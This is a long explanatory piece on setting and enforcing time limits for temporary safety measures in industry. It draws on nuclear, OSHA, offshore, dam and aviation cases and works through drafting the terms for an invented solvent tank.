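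Setting the time limit without a calculation would still involve guesswork. Somebody would probably choose the date on which the repair is due to finish, and that choice would rest on an unrecorded guess about risk.

ONR, by contrast, worries that operators will rely too much on short durations. UK law requires them to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning they must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This duty applies on every day of a temporary arrangement. If a £500 alarm would make a two-week stopgap noticeably safer, the operator must fit it, even if two weeks without the alarm would fall within a numerical risk limit. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025, tells inspectors that ONR does not generally accept a justification "based solely on short duration".

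ONR's draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published in July 2026, goes further. Under the draft, an operator should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging a risk over a longer period. Averaging can make a high short-term risk look acceptable. In the draft, ONR regards an annual risk of death from accidents above 1 in 10,000 for any one person as unacceptable. Suppose a worker spends five weeks exposed to a risk that would be 1 in 1,000 over a full year. Averaged over the year, the worker's risk is about 1 in 10,400, just below the threshold, even though the rate during those five weeks was ten times the threshold.

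Duration still matters, because a £1 million modification that would protect people for only a fortnight may well be grossly disproportionate. In the draft, ONR allows a definite shutdown date to form part of a broader case, but warns inspectors to be cautious when an operator repeatedly extends the period because it has not finished the work. This is the ten-renewals problem from the regulator's side. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR aims to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026).

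British practice is closer to American practice than this suggests, because it also uses time-at-risk reasoning. In separate guidance on fault analysis, ONR tells inspectors that operating rules may allow a planned maintenance state for perhaps weeks, but normally limit an urgent, unplanned one to hours or days so that it adds little to the year's risk. Unlike an American operator, a British operator that meets the numerical criterion must still explain why it can't do more.

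### When stopping is dangerous too

Operators also object that a forced shutdown carries its own risks, and sometimes they are right. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down and needs cooling, and shutting down can itself trigger a fault. If the broken component is part of a cooling system, the shutdown may create the need for that component. ONR accepts this and advises inspectors to weigh the chance that shutting down will require the unavailable system against the risk of continuing to operate until it is repaired.

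Shutting down the plant adds risk once, while running it without the component adds risk every day. Suppose a shutdown adds a risk of 2 in a million, and running without the component adds 5 in 100,000 a year. The two risks are equal after 0.04 years, or about 15 days. If the part will arrive in a week, it is safer to keep the plant running, since the week adds only about 1 in a million. If the part will take two months, running adds about 8 in a million, so the plant should stop at once.

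This causes a problem when a time limit expires. With a risk limit of one in a million, the plant in this example has 7.3 days. Suppose the fitters then need three more days. Running for those three days adds a risk of about 0.4 in a million, a fifth of what a shutdown would add. Neither choice changes the risk already taken over the past week, so by these estimates the plant should keep running, but a rigid limit would force it to take the more dangerous option and shut down.

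But an operator can say "only three more days" every three days, and its own repair estimate can justify the extension each time. An approver can guard against this by making the comparison at the start, using a pessimistic repair time, and by allowing an extension on these grounds only when the parts are on site and the work has begun. The operator should also have to show that stopping is dangerous in its own case. Many chemical processes are most hazardous during startup or shutdown, but a storage tank is about as safe as it can be when nobody is filling it. A grounded aircraft can't crash, and most of the MAX's passengers could have flown on other aircraft.

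### A date for Tarn Lane

In the Tarn Lane record, replacing the trip with an operator raises the overflow frequency by 9 in 1,000 a year. Most overflows would not catch fire, so the site accepts a looser limit than a nuclear plant would: an added overflow chance of 1 in 1,000 per episode. This limit, like the rest of the example, is invented. Dividing that limit by the added frequency gives 0.11 years, or 40 days. A period starting on 1 June would therefore end on 11 July, seven weeks before the new trip is due to be working.

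The approver refuses the measure as proposed. The process safety engineer then finds a battery-powered level alarm for hire, with its own sensor, and estimates that the operator and the alarm together would miss an overfilling tank 1 time in 25 instead of 1 in 10. The tank would then overflow once in 250 years. The increase in overflow frequency falls to 3 in 1,000 a year, so the measure can stay in place for 122 days, until 1 October.

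The approver enters 31 August as the expiry date because the site expects to finish testing the new trip that day. The extra month would allow the maintenance manager to delay the job and would add unnecessary risk. The approver also calculates how reliable the operator and alarm must be for the measure to last until 31 August, and finds that together they can fail no more than about 1 time in 20. The engineer's figure of 1 in 25 is an estimate for a device that has never been used at this tank. The engineer has to show where that figure came from before the first transfer.

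## Writing the expiry and renewal terms

The Tarn Lane approver has entered 31 August as the expiry date. If the new trip is not working on 1 September, the shift supervisor can't tell from the date alone whether to fill tank 4 that morning. Whoever writes the permission also has to specify what happens if nobody decides by then, who can extend it, how often, and what the site must prove first.

### What happens on the day

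A hard limit suits equipment that is safe when idle, such as a storage tank. It works less well where a shutdown would harm people outside the company. Shutting a gas pipeline in January would leave homes without heat, so most officials would extend the permission, and the operator knows this.

The US rule for gas transmission pipelines, 49 CFR 192.933, sets a soft limit on temporary pressure reductions. An operator that can't repair a defect in time can lower the pressure in the pipe. The reduction can last more than 365 days, but the operator must then notify the federal pipeline regulator, explain why the repair is late, and give a technical justification for continuing at the lower pressure.

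A soft limit is easier to defend here than in most places, because a pipe at lower pressure carries less gas. The operator loses money for as long as the temporary measure lasts, so it has a reason to finish the repair even without a deadline. At Tarn Lane, by contrast, a person with a radio and a hired alarm cost little compared with a £90,000 replacement, so having to write a letter explaining the delay would give the site very little reason to make the replacement sooner.

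If a drafter did set a hard time limit for the pipeline, the limit would have to end the use of the damaged pipe and leave the pressure reduction in force.

A drafter can also choose a middle option, which reduces the permission before ending it. Tarn Lane might be allowed to fill the tank to only 50 per cent from 1 September, and have to stop filling it on 1 October. Each week of delay then has a consequence for the site, without a sudden stoppage.

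### The OSHA temporary variance

Congress made most of a drafter's choices about expiry and renewal in section 6(b)(6)(A) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers temporary variances. A *variance* is permission to depart from an OSHA standard, and a temporary variance gives an employer more time to comply with a new one. The text of the section appears in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*.

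Suppose a foundry (an invented one) faces a new limit on metal dust from 1 March, and its new ventilation system won't be ready. To get a temporary variance, it has to go through these steps:

1. Grounds. The foundry must show that it can't comply by 1 March because it can't get the specialists, materials or equipment, or can't finish the building work. Being unable to afford the cost is not a valid reason, according to OSHA, and the application must go in before the standard takes effect.
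2. Interim protection. The foundry must be taking "all available steps" to protect its workers in the meantime. The variance then prescribes the methods it must use, which here might be respirators and shorter shifts.
3. Compliance programme. The foundry must have an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable, with dates for the steps it has taken and will take. Under OSHA's *Variances and other relief under section 6(b)(6)(A)*, people with first-hand knowledge must support its claim that it can't comply in time.
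4. Notice. The foundry gives the workers' representative a copy of the application, posts a summary, and tells workers that they can ask for a hearing. OSHA can't grant the variance until workers have had that notice and that chance. To cover the wait, it can issue an *interim order*, and it may do so after hearing only from the employer.
5. Length. The variance lasts as long as the foundry needs to comply, up to a maximum of one year.
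6. Renewal. OSHA can renew it no more than twice. Each time the foundry must still meet all the requirements, and it must apply at least 90 days before the variance expires.

If the variance runs out without a renewal, the standard applies in full, so this is a hard limit.

The second step requires less of an employer than a permanent variance does. A permanent variance has no built-in end date, and to get one, an employer must show that its own method is as safe as the standard. Congress accepted less protection for workers in exchange for a time limit.

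With a one-year variance, the foundry has to apply for renewal by day 275. If it hasn't done so and its supplier goes bankrupt on day 300, it can't renew. A cautious employer will therefore apply by day 275 whether or not it expects to need more time. A variance shorter than 90 days can never be renewed, because the filing deadline would fall before the variance began.

### Two readings of one sentence

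The Act clearly limits the first period, but its limit on renewals has two possible readings. It provides that "No interim renewal of an order" may last longer than 180 days. OSHA's *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024) treats this as the maximum for each of the two renewals. On that reading, the longest possible variance is 365 + 180 + 180 = 725 days, or just under two years.

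The other reading depends on the word "interim". Earlier in the same paragraph, an interim order is one that holds until OSHA makes a decision. An interim renewal would then be a provisional extension while OSHA considers the full renewal, which could presumably last up to a year like the original, for a total of three years.

The second reading seems to fit the text better. OSHA's rules require it to decide a renewal in the same way as the original application, with notice to workers and an opportunity for a hearing, which takes time. An application 90 days before expiry, followed by 180 days of provisional cover, would give the agency 270 days. But OSHA runs the programme and uses the shorter reading, so an employer would be unwise to plan on three years.

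Neither total includes time spent under an interim order before the grant. OSHA reports that granting a variance typically takes about a year. The foundry could therefore work under an interim order for a year and then hold the variance for up to 725 days, which comes to nearly three years even on the shorter reading. The Act sets no maximum for the interim order, although it is the one stage that can begin before workers have had a chance of a hearing. (US hazardous-waste sites ran on a comparable provisional permission, called interim status.)

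Interim orders can last a long time. In March 2026, OSHA's *Variances in Effect & Interim Orders* still listed two from November 2023, both relaxing a rule for divers at a NASA training pool. These two probably don't make the divers much less safe. The rule is too old for a temporary variance, so the orders must be tied to applications for permanent ones, and OSHA grants that kind of interim order only if it finds the alternative at least as protective. An interim order for a temporary variance doesn't have to meet that test, yet it can stay in effect just as long.

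### How often employers use it

Employers seldom ask for temporary variances. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* lists 13 applications for them, six denied and seven withdrawn. Four arrived after the standard had taken effect, and OSHA recorded that the employers in four others didn't need a variance. OSHA estimates in *Occupational Safety and Health Act Variance Regulations* (2025), a filing about its paperwork, that it receives about 12 variance applications a year and that over 83 per cent are for permanent variances. That leaves at most two a year for all other types, including temporary variances. To estimate its workload, OSHA assumes 11 denials and one grant a year.

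The list of variances in effect in March 2026 had 13 permanent ones, the oldest from 1976, and no temporary ones. That doesn't prove that OSHA never grants temporary variances, because one granted years ago might not appear on any of these lists. OSHA's *Completed Variance Projects* has a column for the date of a permanent grant but none for a temporary one.

The timetable is one likely reason for the low numbers. If a new standard takes effect 90 days after publication and OSHA needs a year to decide, an employer that applies on the day of publication won't get an answer until nine months after the standard takes effect. Without an interim order, it would be violating the standard for those nine months, and it may have finished the work by the time OSHA decides.

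OSHA may also be applying the wrong test. In 2015 Avantor Performance Materials, a chemical manufacturer, asked to use non-compliant workplace labels for six months after a new labelling rule took effect. OSHA denied the request, and the recorded reason is that the proposal was "not as protective as standard", which is the test for a permanent variance. OSHA may have had other grounds, since the list gives only a few words for each case. But almost no temporary variance could pass the permanent-variance test, because an employer that could match the standard's protection would have little need for a temporary variance.

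The OSHA variance is a good model for drafting, but there are so few cases that they provide almost no evidence on whether its terms make employers finish sooner.

### Terms for renewal

OSHA requires an employer applying for a variance to show that its application more likely than not meets the requirements. The employer has the repair records and test results, whereas OSHA decides almost entirely on paper, since it estimates that it makes about one site visit every four years in connection with variance applications. Letting a permission continue unless the regulator can show that it is dangerous would spare operators from rearguing a settled case, but a shortage of inspectors would then be enough for a permission to continue.

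In a useful renewal application, the operator shows how the temporary measure has performed in tests and in use, explains why the repair is late, and gives a new completion date. The approver should give little weight to the absence of an accident, for the reasons that applied to the shuttle's O-rings.

The Assistant Secretary of Labor who heads OSHA decides both the original application and the renewals. An official who knows the case can compare the employer's promised dates with what happened. But someone who has already found an arrangement acceptable has a reason to keep doing so. Sending the renewal to a more senior person avoids this, and managers may try harder to finish if they would otherwise have to explain the delay to their superiors. The senior person usually knows less about the equipment, though, and may depend on a briefing from the people who want the extension. Senior people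 in a company also tend to be responsible for profits. Tarn Lane's site director outranks the process safety engineer but is accountable for the £30,000 of output lost each day the tank is idle. A senior safety officer from outside the site would be a better choice.

A cap on the number of renewals doesn't limit the total time unless each renewal also has a maximum length. Congress tried to set both, but left room for a disagreement of about a year over the total. A drafter can avoid this by setting a final calendar date that no renewal can pass. But some repairs take longer than anybody expected, and the operator must then stop operating or break the rule. Officials may respond by creating a new kind of permission outside the cap. It is better to refuse the measure at the start if a pessimistic estimate of the repair time runs past the final date.

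The operator's progress on the permanent fix should also affect the permission before the end date. The Act requires dates in the compliance programme but doesn't specify what happens if the employer misses one partway through. A drafter could make some of these dates binding, for example by ending the permission if the operator hasn't ordered the part within a week. The operator controls when the order is placed, and a missed order can be discovered while there is still time to act. Delivery depends on a supplier, so a late delivery is a better reason to review the permission early than to end it automatically. If every missed date ended the permission, operators would promise later dates.

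Workers should know about the permission because they can see whether the operator is keeping to it. The people on the shift can tell whether somebody is standing at tank 4 during a transfer, which a regulator can't tell from a form. The Act also requires OSHA to publish its reasons for any exemption or extension of time in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The case for secrecy is that an application may contain trade secrets, and a public list of disabled safeguards could help a saboteur. OSHA lets employers ask it to protect confidential business information, which can keep trade secrets private without hiding the whole application.

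The Act ties duration to notice in one other section, section 16, which lets the Secretary of Labor exempt employers from the Act's requirements to avoid seriously impairing national defence. According to the U.S. Code (2023), an exemption can't last more than six months unless the affected employees have been notified and have had an opportunity for a hearing.

The table compares these terms with the aircraft and nuclear plant regimes from the previous section. The emergency temporary standard is a protective rule that OSHA can issue immediately when workers face a grave danger, so in that row the protection itself might expire.

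| Regime | Longest period | If nobody acts by the end | Renewals | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA temporary variance | The time needed to comply, up to one year | The variance ends and the standard applies | Two, of up to 180 days each on OSHA's reading | The head of OSHA, after notice to workers and a chance of a hearing |
| OSHA interim order | Until OSHA decides on the variance | The order continues | None needed | The head of OSHA, who may hear only the employer |
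| National defence exemption | Six months without notice to workers and a chance of a hearing | The exemption ends, unless workers have had both | No cap in section 16 | The Secretary of Labor |
| OSHA emergency temporary standard | OSHA must issue a final standard within six months | The Act keeps the standard in effect until a final one replaces it, and doesn't provide for a missed deadline | None mentioned | The Secretary of Labor |
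| Aircraft minimum equipment list, class C | 10 days | The aircraft may not fly | One, of up to 10 days | The airline, which notifies the regulator |
| US nuclear risk-informed completion time | As calculated, up to 30 days | The operator normally shuts the reactor down | None beyond the 30 days | The operator, under a programme the regulator has approved |

Operators decide for themselves only in the last two rows, where the limits are days or weeks and the machine stops if they miss a deadline. Allowing that discretion in exchange for such strict limits seems sensible. The interim order has the weakest terms of the six, probably because its drafters expected it to be short-lived.

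### A clause for Tarn Lane

The approver at Tarn Lane drafts these terms:

> 1. Staff may fill tank 4 without a working trip, using the measures in the approval record. They may not start a transfer after 31 August.
> 2. The company's head of process safety may renew this permission once, to a date no later than 1 October, if the site shows that the measures still work and that it has made progress on the permanent fix.
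> 3. The site must apply by 25 August and post the application where the tank operators work. If the site has no written renewal by 31 August, the deadline in clause 1 stands.

The head of process safety works outside the site. The added risk reaches the limit the site accepted on 1 October, so no renewal can run past that date. The new trip is due on 24 August, so the site will know whether it has arrived before it has to apply for renewal. Under the last sentence, an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal.

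A manager under pressure to keep the plant running could still comply with every word and defeat the purpose. One way is to start a transfer at 11 pm on 31 August and never finish it. The plant draws solvent out of the tank all day, so if staff leave the inlet valve slightly open, the same transfer can run for weeks. The approver can close this gap by limiting the flow of solvent instead of the start of a transfer:

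> No solvent may enter tank 4 after 31 August without a working trip, whenever the transfer began.

The site could also swap one temporary measure for another. On 31 August it returns the hired alarm, installs a camera, and fills in a new approval record for what is, on paper, a different measure. Clause 2 limits the renewal of "this permission", and the camera has a permission of its own, with a new end date and another renewal. By repeating this the site could put off the repair indefinitely. The time limit therefore has to follow the missing trip:

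> These limits cover all filling of tank 4 without a working trip, under this or any other permission. Time runs from 1 June, and changing the temporary measure does not restart it.

A much better substitute might justify a later date, but the site would have to ask the head of process safety to change the limit itself.

The third weakness is the word "progress". The maintenance manager could submit the minutes of three meetings and a revised schedule, all genuine, while the new trip is still in pieces at the maker's factory. The approver should name something that a person can go and check:

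> The site may apply for renewal only if the new trip and valve motor are on site, or the maker has confirmed in writing that it has dispatched them.

The site will object that this makes it pay £30,000 a day for the maker's delay. It has a point, since it ordered the part on the first day and can't build one itself. But unlike the person standing next to the tank during each transfer, the site could have chosen another maker, negotiated a penalty for late delivery, or paid for faster production.

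## Carrying out the reviews and closing the measure

Tarn Lane's permission lasts 13 weeks, but the hired alarm could fail in the first week, so somebody has to check the arrangement before the end date. How often they need to check depends on how quickly it can fail unnoticed. If a hidden fault is equally likely to start on any day, it lasts on average for half the interval between tests, which is three and a half days with weekly tests and about 15 days with monthly ones. Tarn Lane chooses weekly reviews.

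### The review, step by step

The process safety engineer works through four questions and then makes a decision.

1. Does the measure still work? The engineer turns up unannounced during a transfer, sometimes on a night shift, and looks for the trained operator at the tank. The operator closes the hand valve while the engineer times it, and they test the alarm with its sensor in liquid. A signed log is no substitute, because people can sign for checks that nobody made.

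2. Have conditions changed? The approval record assumes that a transfer runs past its stopping point about once in ten years. If the site has been making twice as many transfers since June, the engineer should expect twice as many overruns, and the longest acceptable period falls from 122 days to 61. Welding near the tank or a new operator on the shift would matter too.

3. How far has the permanent fix moved? The engineer compares the current completion date with the one promised at the last review. If four weeks have passed and the date has moved by four weeks, the repair is no closer. If the date has moved by two weeks, the repair is approaching at half speed, and a job with eight weeks to go will take 16 unless something changes.

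4. What else is out of order? The engineer lists every temporary measure in force and works out the risk with all of them in place together.

| What the engineer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The permanent fix is in place and has passed an independent test | Close the measure |
| The measure works, the repair is on schedule and the total risk is within the limit | Let it continue, or recommend renewal, with conditions to deal with any weakness |
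| The measure works, but the repair is slipping or the total risk is close to the limit | Escalate to somebody who can provide money or people |
| The measure has failed, or the total risk is over the limit | Stop filling the tank |

Escalation needs its own deadline. If the engineer writes to the site director and filling continues until the director replies, a slow reply has the same effect as a renewal. The engineer's letter should state when filling will stop if the director doesn't reply.

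### Limiting the number of measures

The fourth question is easier to answer when there are few temporary measures. The IAEA's requirements for nuclear power plants limit temporary modifications "in time and number" to keep their combined effect on safety small. Its guide on modifications, SSG-71, recommends ways for operators to do this. The guide covers modifications such as bypass pipes, disconnected wires and disabled interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action).

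The guide requires the same approval for a temporary modification as for a permanent one. If the modification affects safety equipment, people who neither designed nor installed it should review it. Staff label it at the equipment and in the control room, and mark it on the drawings and procedures, so that nobody relies on outdated information. To follow the guide at Flixborough, engineers would first have had to replace the chalk sketch with a proper drawing.

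The operator regularly reviews whether each temporary modification is still needed and whether the instructions match what is installed. The plant manager receives a status report, typically every month. Anyone proposing a further change has to consider the temporary modifications already in place. If a temporary modification outlasts its time limit, the operator has to justify the overrun and set a new limit.

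The guide gives no figure for either limit. One number would hardly suit every plant, but without a number a manager can let a list of 20 temporary modifications grow to 30 without breaking any rule. A plant could set its own cap and require staff to close one modification before opening another once they reach it. But staff with a full list might make the next change without recording it, which is worse than a long list.

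An operator can also close a temporary modification by making it permanent, which makes sense when the stopgap proves good enough to keep. Doing so can also clear an overdue item without any repair, so the change should get as much scrutiny as a new design. The IAEA expects it to go through the established procedure for permanent modifications.

### Adding up the risk offshore

People on an oil or gas platform live and work close to hazardous equipment, and spare parts arrive by boat or helicopter. When a safety-critical control such as a gas detector or fire pump partly or completely fails, UK operators carry out an *operational risk assessment* (ORA). They examine the hazards the control protected against, the measures that could stand in for it, and whether the platform can keep running in the meantime. *Operational Risk Assessment (ORA)*, guidance from the trade body Offshore Energies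 UK (OEUK), stresses strong governance of these decisions.

OEUK's *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* cover any equipment, procedure or person that can't function as intended, because an assessment that starts from one broken item can easily overlook the others. Maintenance backlogs and poorly planned changes count as well as degraded safety equipment. This is wider than a list of temporary measures, which might never include a backlog of late repairs. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, also expects its offshore inspectors to make sure that operators have considered cumulative risk, according to its *Inspection of loss of containment*.

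Adding the separate risks can give a total that is far too low. Suppose a vapour detector beside tank 4 at Tarn Lane normally catches nine overflows in ten, but breaks down in July. The site replaces it with a patrol that catches one in two. The table gives the frequency of undetected overflows, assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

| State of the safeguards | Undetected overflows per 10,000 years | Rise |
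|---|---|---|
| Trip and detector both working | 1 | – |
| Trip replaced by operator and hired alarm | 4 | 3 |
| Detector replaced by patrol | 5 | 4 |
| Both replaced | 20 | 19 |

Two engineers assessing the failures separately would find rises of 3 and 4, and a manager who added them would get 7. The actual rise is 19, because the detector matters more when overflows are more frequent. Even 19 is too low if the substitutes depend on each other. A short-staffed shift supervisor might give the patrol to the operator who is supposed to stay at the tank, and each assessment would still look correct on its own.

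NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, offers a partial remedy for hurried assessments. Its *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025) favours planning for likely failures before there is pressure to resume production. Planners can't know what else will be broken when the plan is needed, so the operator has to reassess it for cumulative risk before using it. NOPSEMA adds that an operational risk assessment should not serve to justify an operator's intent to continue operations. This is hard to enforce because most operators begin the assessment hoping to continue. An inspector could ask to see the assessments that ended in a shutdown. If an operator has done a hundred assessments and none led to a shutdown, the inspector should look closely at how it reaches its conclusions.

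### A third renewal at Tarn Lane

The clause drafted for Tarn Lane allows a single renewal. Suppose that the approver had instead let the site renew every month for as long as necessary, and that the new trip has still not arrived by late October. The site asks for a third renewal. Its three applications contain these entries:

| Entry | First renewal, to 30 September | Second renewal, to 31 October | Third renewal, to 30 November |
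|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the measure works | Hand valve closed in 40 seconds, trial of 1 June | Hand valve closed in 40 seconds, trial of 1 June | Hand valve closed in 40 seconds, trial of 1 June |
| Operator's duty | Stands at the tank during every transfer | Attends every transfer | Is available by radio during every transfer |
| New trip working by | 30 September | 31 October | 30 November |
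| Added chance of an overflow during the renewal | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Somebody has copied the evidence from one form to the next. The date shows that nobody has repeated the trial since June, and the valve may have stiffened since then. The identical result would not be enough to show copying, because a new trial might well give 40 seconds again.

The operator's duty has changed a little each time. "Attends" could mean standing beside the tank, and somebody who attends is presumably available by radio, but by the third form the operator could be in the control room, unable to reach the hand valve. Nobody had to approve that change openly. A reviewer who compares each form only with the previous one will probably miss it, as NASA's reviewers did with the shuttle's O-rings. Staff at one US reactor redefined their fire watches in a similar way. The simplest defence is to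 compare every application with the original approval record.

A repair date that moves to the end of the new renewal period each time suggests that someone took it from the form without calling the supplier. Real delays are less regular, and a supplier might lose nine days and then recover four.

Each month's added risk looks acceptable only because every form counts the risk from zero again. Over the whole period from 1 June to 30 November, the added chance of an overflow is about 1.5 in 1,000. The site reached its limit on 1 October, so the approver should already have refused the second renewal.

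The approver should refuse the third and stop transfers that day. The original approval forbids any transfer without the trained operator at the tank, and the site has in effect admitted in writing that it no longer meets this condition.

### Six years at Wolf Creek Dam

A temporary measure can also last for years under reviews that seem to work. The US Army Corps of Engineers calls its temporary safety measures for defective dams *interim risk reduction measures*. *Safety of Dams* (2014), the Corps' regulation for its own dams, sets out the procedure. The Corps classifies dams by how urgently they need action, and the local district office must write a plan for any dam in the top three classes. The plan is due within 60 days of classification for the most urgent class, 90 for the next and 120 for the third. Headquarters also reviews the plan before the regional division approves it.

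The district must always consider lowering the reservoir and improving local evacuation plans. It shouldn't wait for a risk assessment before lowering the water. Interim measures should normally be in place within six months, since measures that take longer probably belong with the permanent fix. For the two most urgent classes, the district and division review the plan every year, or sooner if conditions change. An example is a rise in readings from piezometers, which measure water pressure inside a dam and its foundation. A significantly altered plan needs the same approval as a new one.

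The regulation's chapter on interim measures sets no maximum duration. Rebuilding part of a dam takes years, and projects wait in a national queue for money, so a district can't promise by itself when the work will be finished. It also can't simply drain the reservoir, because that can harm the people who depend on it for water or flood protection. The weakness is that the district, the division and headquarters all belong to the Corps, although they may call in outside experts.

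Most of the work at Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky predates this edition of the regulation. The dam stands on limestone, and water seeping through the rock threatened its foundation. Between 1975 and 1979 a contractor built an underground wall, meant as a permanent fix for an earlier leak, but it was too short and too shallow, and the seepage grew worse again.

On 22 January 2007, the Corps announced that it would immediately lower the lake behind the dam to 680 feet above sea level. *Wolf Creek Dam at High Risk of Failure*, a news report on the announcement, gives the normal levels as 723 feet in summer and 690 in winter. The restriction was to last for the rest of the year, and the Corps planned to reconsider it in September or October, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Wolf Creek National Fish Hatchery to Remain Open During Dam Rehab Project* (2007).

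The Corps announced its decision early, on 27 July, in *U. S. Army Corps of Engineers to Continue Elevation 680 at Lake Cumberland* (2007). It would keep the lake at 680 feet unless conditions worsened. It had new evidence of less seepage, slightly lower piezometer readings and fewer wet spots downstream. These improvements showed that the restriction was working, but they did not justify raising the lake because the low water had caused them.

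In June 2008 the lake was still at 680 feet and the Corps was completing its evaluation of a contract for a new wall, according to *Lake Cumberland Level Remains At 680* (2008). The Corps awarded the contract that July and put the cost at $420 million in its *Wolf Creek Dam Safety Project Update* (2013). Contractors finished the last of the wall's 1,197 concrete piles on 6 March 2013, 239 days ahead of schedule, according to Getty's *Wolf Creek Dam Safety Project Team Cumberland Update* (2014).

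The Corps returned the lake to its normal summer level in stages. The water had reached 701 feet by the time of a ceremony that spring, the military news service DVIDS reported, and the Corps limited it to 705 feet for the 2013 recreation season. Raising the lake gradually tested the wall under a growing load while the Corps could still lower the water if the readings worsened.

An endangered fish then delayed the end of the restriction. In December 2013, a survey confirmed that the duskytail darter was living in five miles of stream that the lower lake had exposed. Raising the water would flood this habitat, so the Corps kept the 705-foot maximum while it consulted the wildlife service, according to OutdoorHub's *Corps, Fish and Wildlife Service Address Compliance Requirements at Lake Cumberland*. The formal consultation was still on Getty's agenda on 30 April 2014. People and animals had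 adapted to the temporary measure over seven years, so ending it could now cause harm.

Six years from the first restriction to the finished wall is a long time, but the Corps doesn't seem to have neglected the problem. It reconsidered the lake level using new measurements, and the repair progressed between announcements. The low lake also reduced recreation in the area and left a fish hatchery without one of its three water intakes, which put pressure on the Corps to finish. Wolf Creek is therefore weak evidence that reviews alone speed up repairs.

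### A deadline met, and a bad repair

China Airlines replaced a temporary repair on time, but the permanent repair eventually destroyed the aircraft. On 7 February 1980, one of the airline's Boeing 747s landed in Hong Kong with its nose too high and scraped its tail along the runway. The crew flew it back to Taiwan unpressurised that day, and mechanics covered the damage overnight with two *doublers*, aluminium sheets that reinforce the skin. They were instructed to make a permanent repair within four months, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-200*, an account of the accident. The permanent repair was logged as complete on 25 May, about two weeks early.

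Boeing's manual required mechanics to cut out the damaged skin and fit a doubler that extended well into sound metal on every side. The mechanics left the scratched skin in place and fitted a doubler that was too short, according to Taiwan's official report, the Aviation Safety Council's *In-Flight Breakup Over the Taiwan Strait Northeast of Makung, Penghu Island* (2005). Sanding marks suggest that somebody had tried to sand the scratches out instead. Some of the scratches ran just outside the last row of rivets but still under the edge of the doubler. Each flight stretched the skin as the cabin pressurised, and cracks grew from the scratches, out of sight.

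On 25 May 2002, exactly 22 years after the logbook entry, the aircraft broke up at 34,900 feet while flying from Taipei to Hong Kong as Flight 611, killing all 225 people on board. The Aviation Safety Council concluded that the rear lower fuselage had very probably failed. It believed that a continuous crack at least 71 inches long had existed before the break-up, and its analysis showed that a 58-inch crack was enough to endanger the structure in normal flight.

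The airline had classed the permanent repair as minor, so it needed little documentation and few approvals. Hannon and Ionides reported in Flight International that Boeing's Hong Kong office had noted the temporary repair, but that nobody consulted its Taipei office about the permanent one. The temporary patch, which was meant to last four months, therefore seems to have had more outside attention than the permanent repair, which was meant to last for the life of the aircraft.

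The airline had later chances to find the damage. A corrosion inspection of the area, due in November 1997, took place 13 months late. The deadline was set in calendar time, but the airline scheduled the inspection by how much it expected the aircraft to fly. The aircraft flew less than expected, so the inspection slipped, and neither the airline's own oversight nor the regulator's audits caught the error. Even an inspection on time might not have found the crack. The doubler hid it, and the council found that even a high-frequency electrical test from outside could not have detected a crack underneath. Photographs from November 2001 showed stains around the repair, a possible sign of air leaking through damaged skin, but nobody recognised them as a warning.

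The best time to check the repair was in May 1980, after the mechanics had prepared the skin and before they riveted the sheet over it. An inspector with the manual could have seen then that the scratched metal was still there. Once the sheet was on, the patch and the logbook entry looked the same as they would have for a sound repair. The FAA also compares the case to Japan Airlines Flight 123, which crashed in 1985, killing 520 people, after mechanics did not follow the approved design for a permanent repair.

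After the Flight 611 accident, the FAA put a time limit on some 747 repairs that were supposed to be permanent. It ordered operators to look for similar tail-strike repairs on their aircraft. Depending on the doubler (the sheet covering the damaged skin), they had to inspect the skin or remove the doubler and examine the metal underneath before the doubler had made 10,000 flights.

At Tarn Lane, the close-out check should begin before the fitters finish. Someone who didn't install the new trip compares the wiring with the design while the cabinet is still open, then raises the level signal to 90 per cent and watches the inlet valve close. The operator and the hired alarm stay in place until the trip passes this test. If the site returned the alarm that morning and the trip failed in the afternoon, the tank would have less protection than it had in August.

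Once the trip has passed its test, the site restores the alarm and the usual filling level of 85 per cent, and withdraws the temporary instructions. The IAEA recommends a final check that the temporary arrangements used during the work have been removed and that the documents match the plant. The site should keep the test results and photographs of the wiring for as long as the tank is in use. China Airlines said that no regulation had required it to keep its repair records for more than two years.

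## Evidence from US nuclear plants, where temporary measures had no fixed limit

The operator of a US reactor may have only 72 hours to repair a failed pump before it has to shut the reactor down, but there is no comparable limit for repairing a faulty fire barrier around that pump's cables. The operator can start a fire watch and keep the reactor running, as long as it repairs the barrier "promptly". US plants have worked this way for decades, so their history is some of the best evidence of what happens when temporary measures have inspections but no end date.

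### From Browns Ferry to the failed fire wraps

On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The fire impaired the reactor's cooling systems and kept operators from monitoring the reactor normally.

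Older plants such as Browns Ferry had little space between the cables of a safety system and those of its backup, so one fire could disable both. In November 1980, the NRC issued rules to prevent this. If both sets of cables run through the same area, the operator has to protect one of them in one of three ways:

- more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system
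- a barrier that can withstand a fire for three hours
- a barrier that can withstand a fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system

These rules applied to plants that were operating before 1979, and the NRC put similar conditions in the licences of newer ones.

Many operators used a *fire wrap*, a fire-resistant material that encloses the cables. One of the most common, Thermo-Lag, had passed its manufacturer's tests, but in the late 1980s it began to fail new ones. In 1992, the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency and the operators had accepted test results that later turned out to be falsified. The NRC told operators to take compensatory measures and plan a solution. The affair also led the NRC to reassess its own fire reviews and inspections, according to its *Issue 181*.

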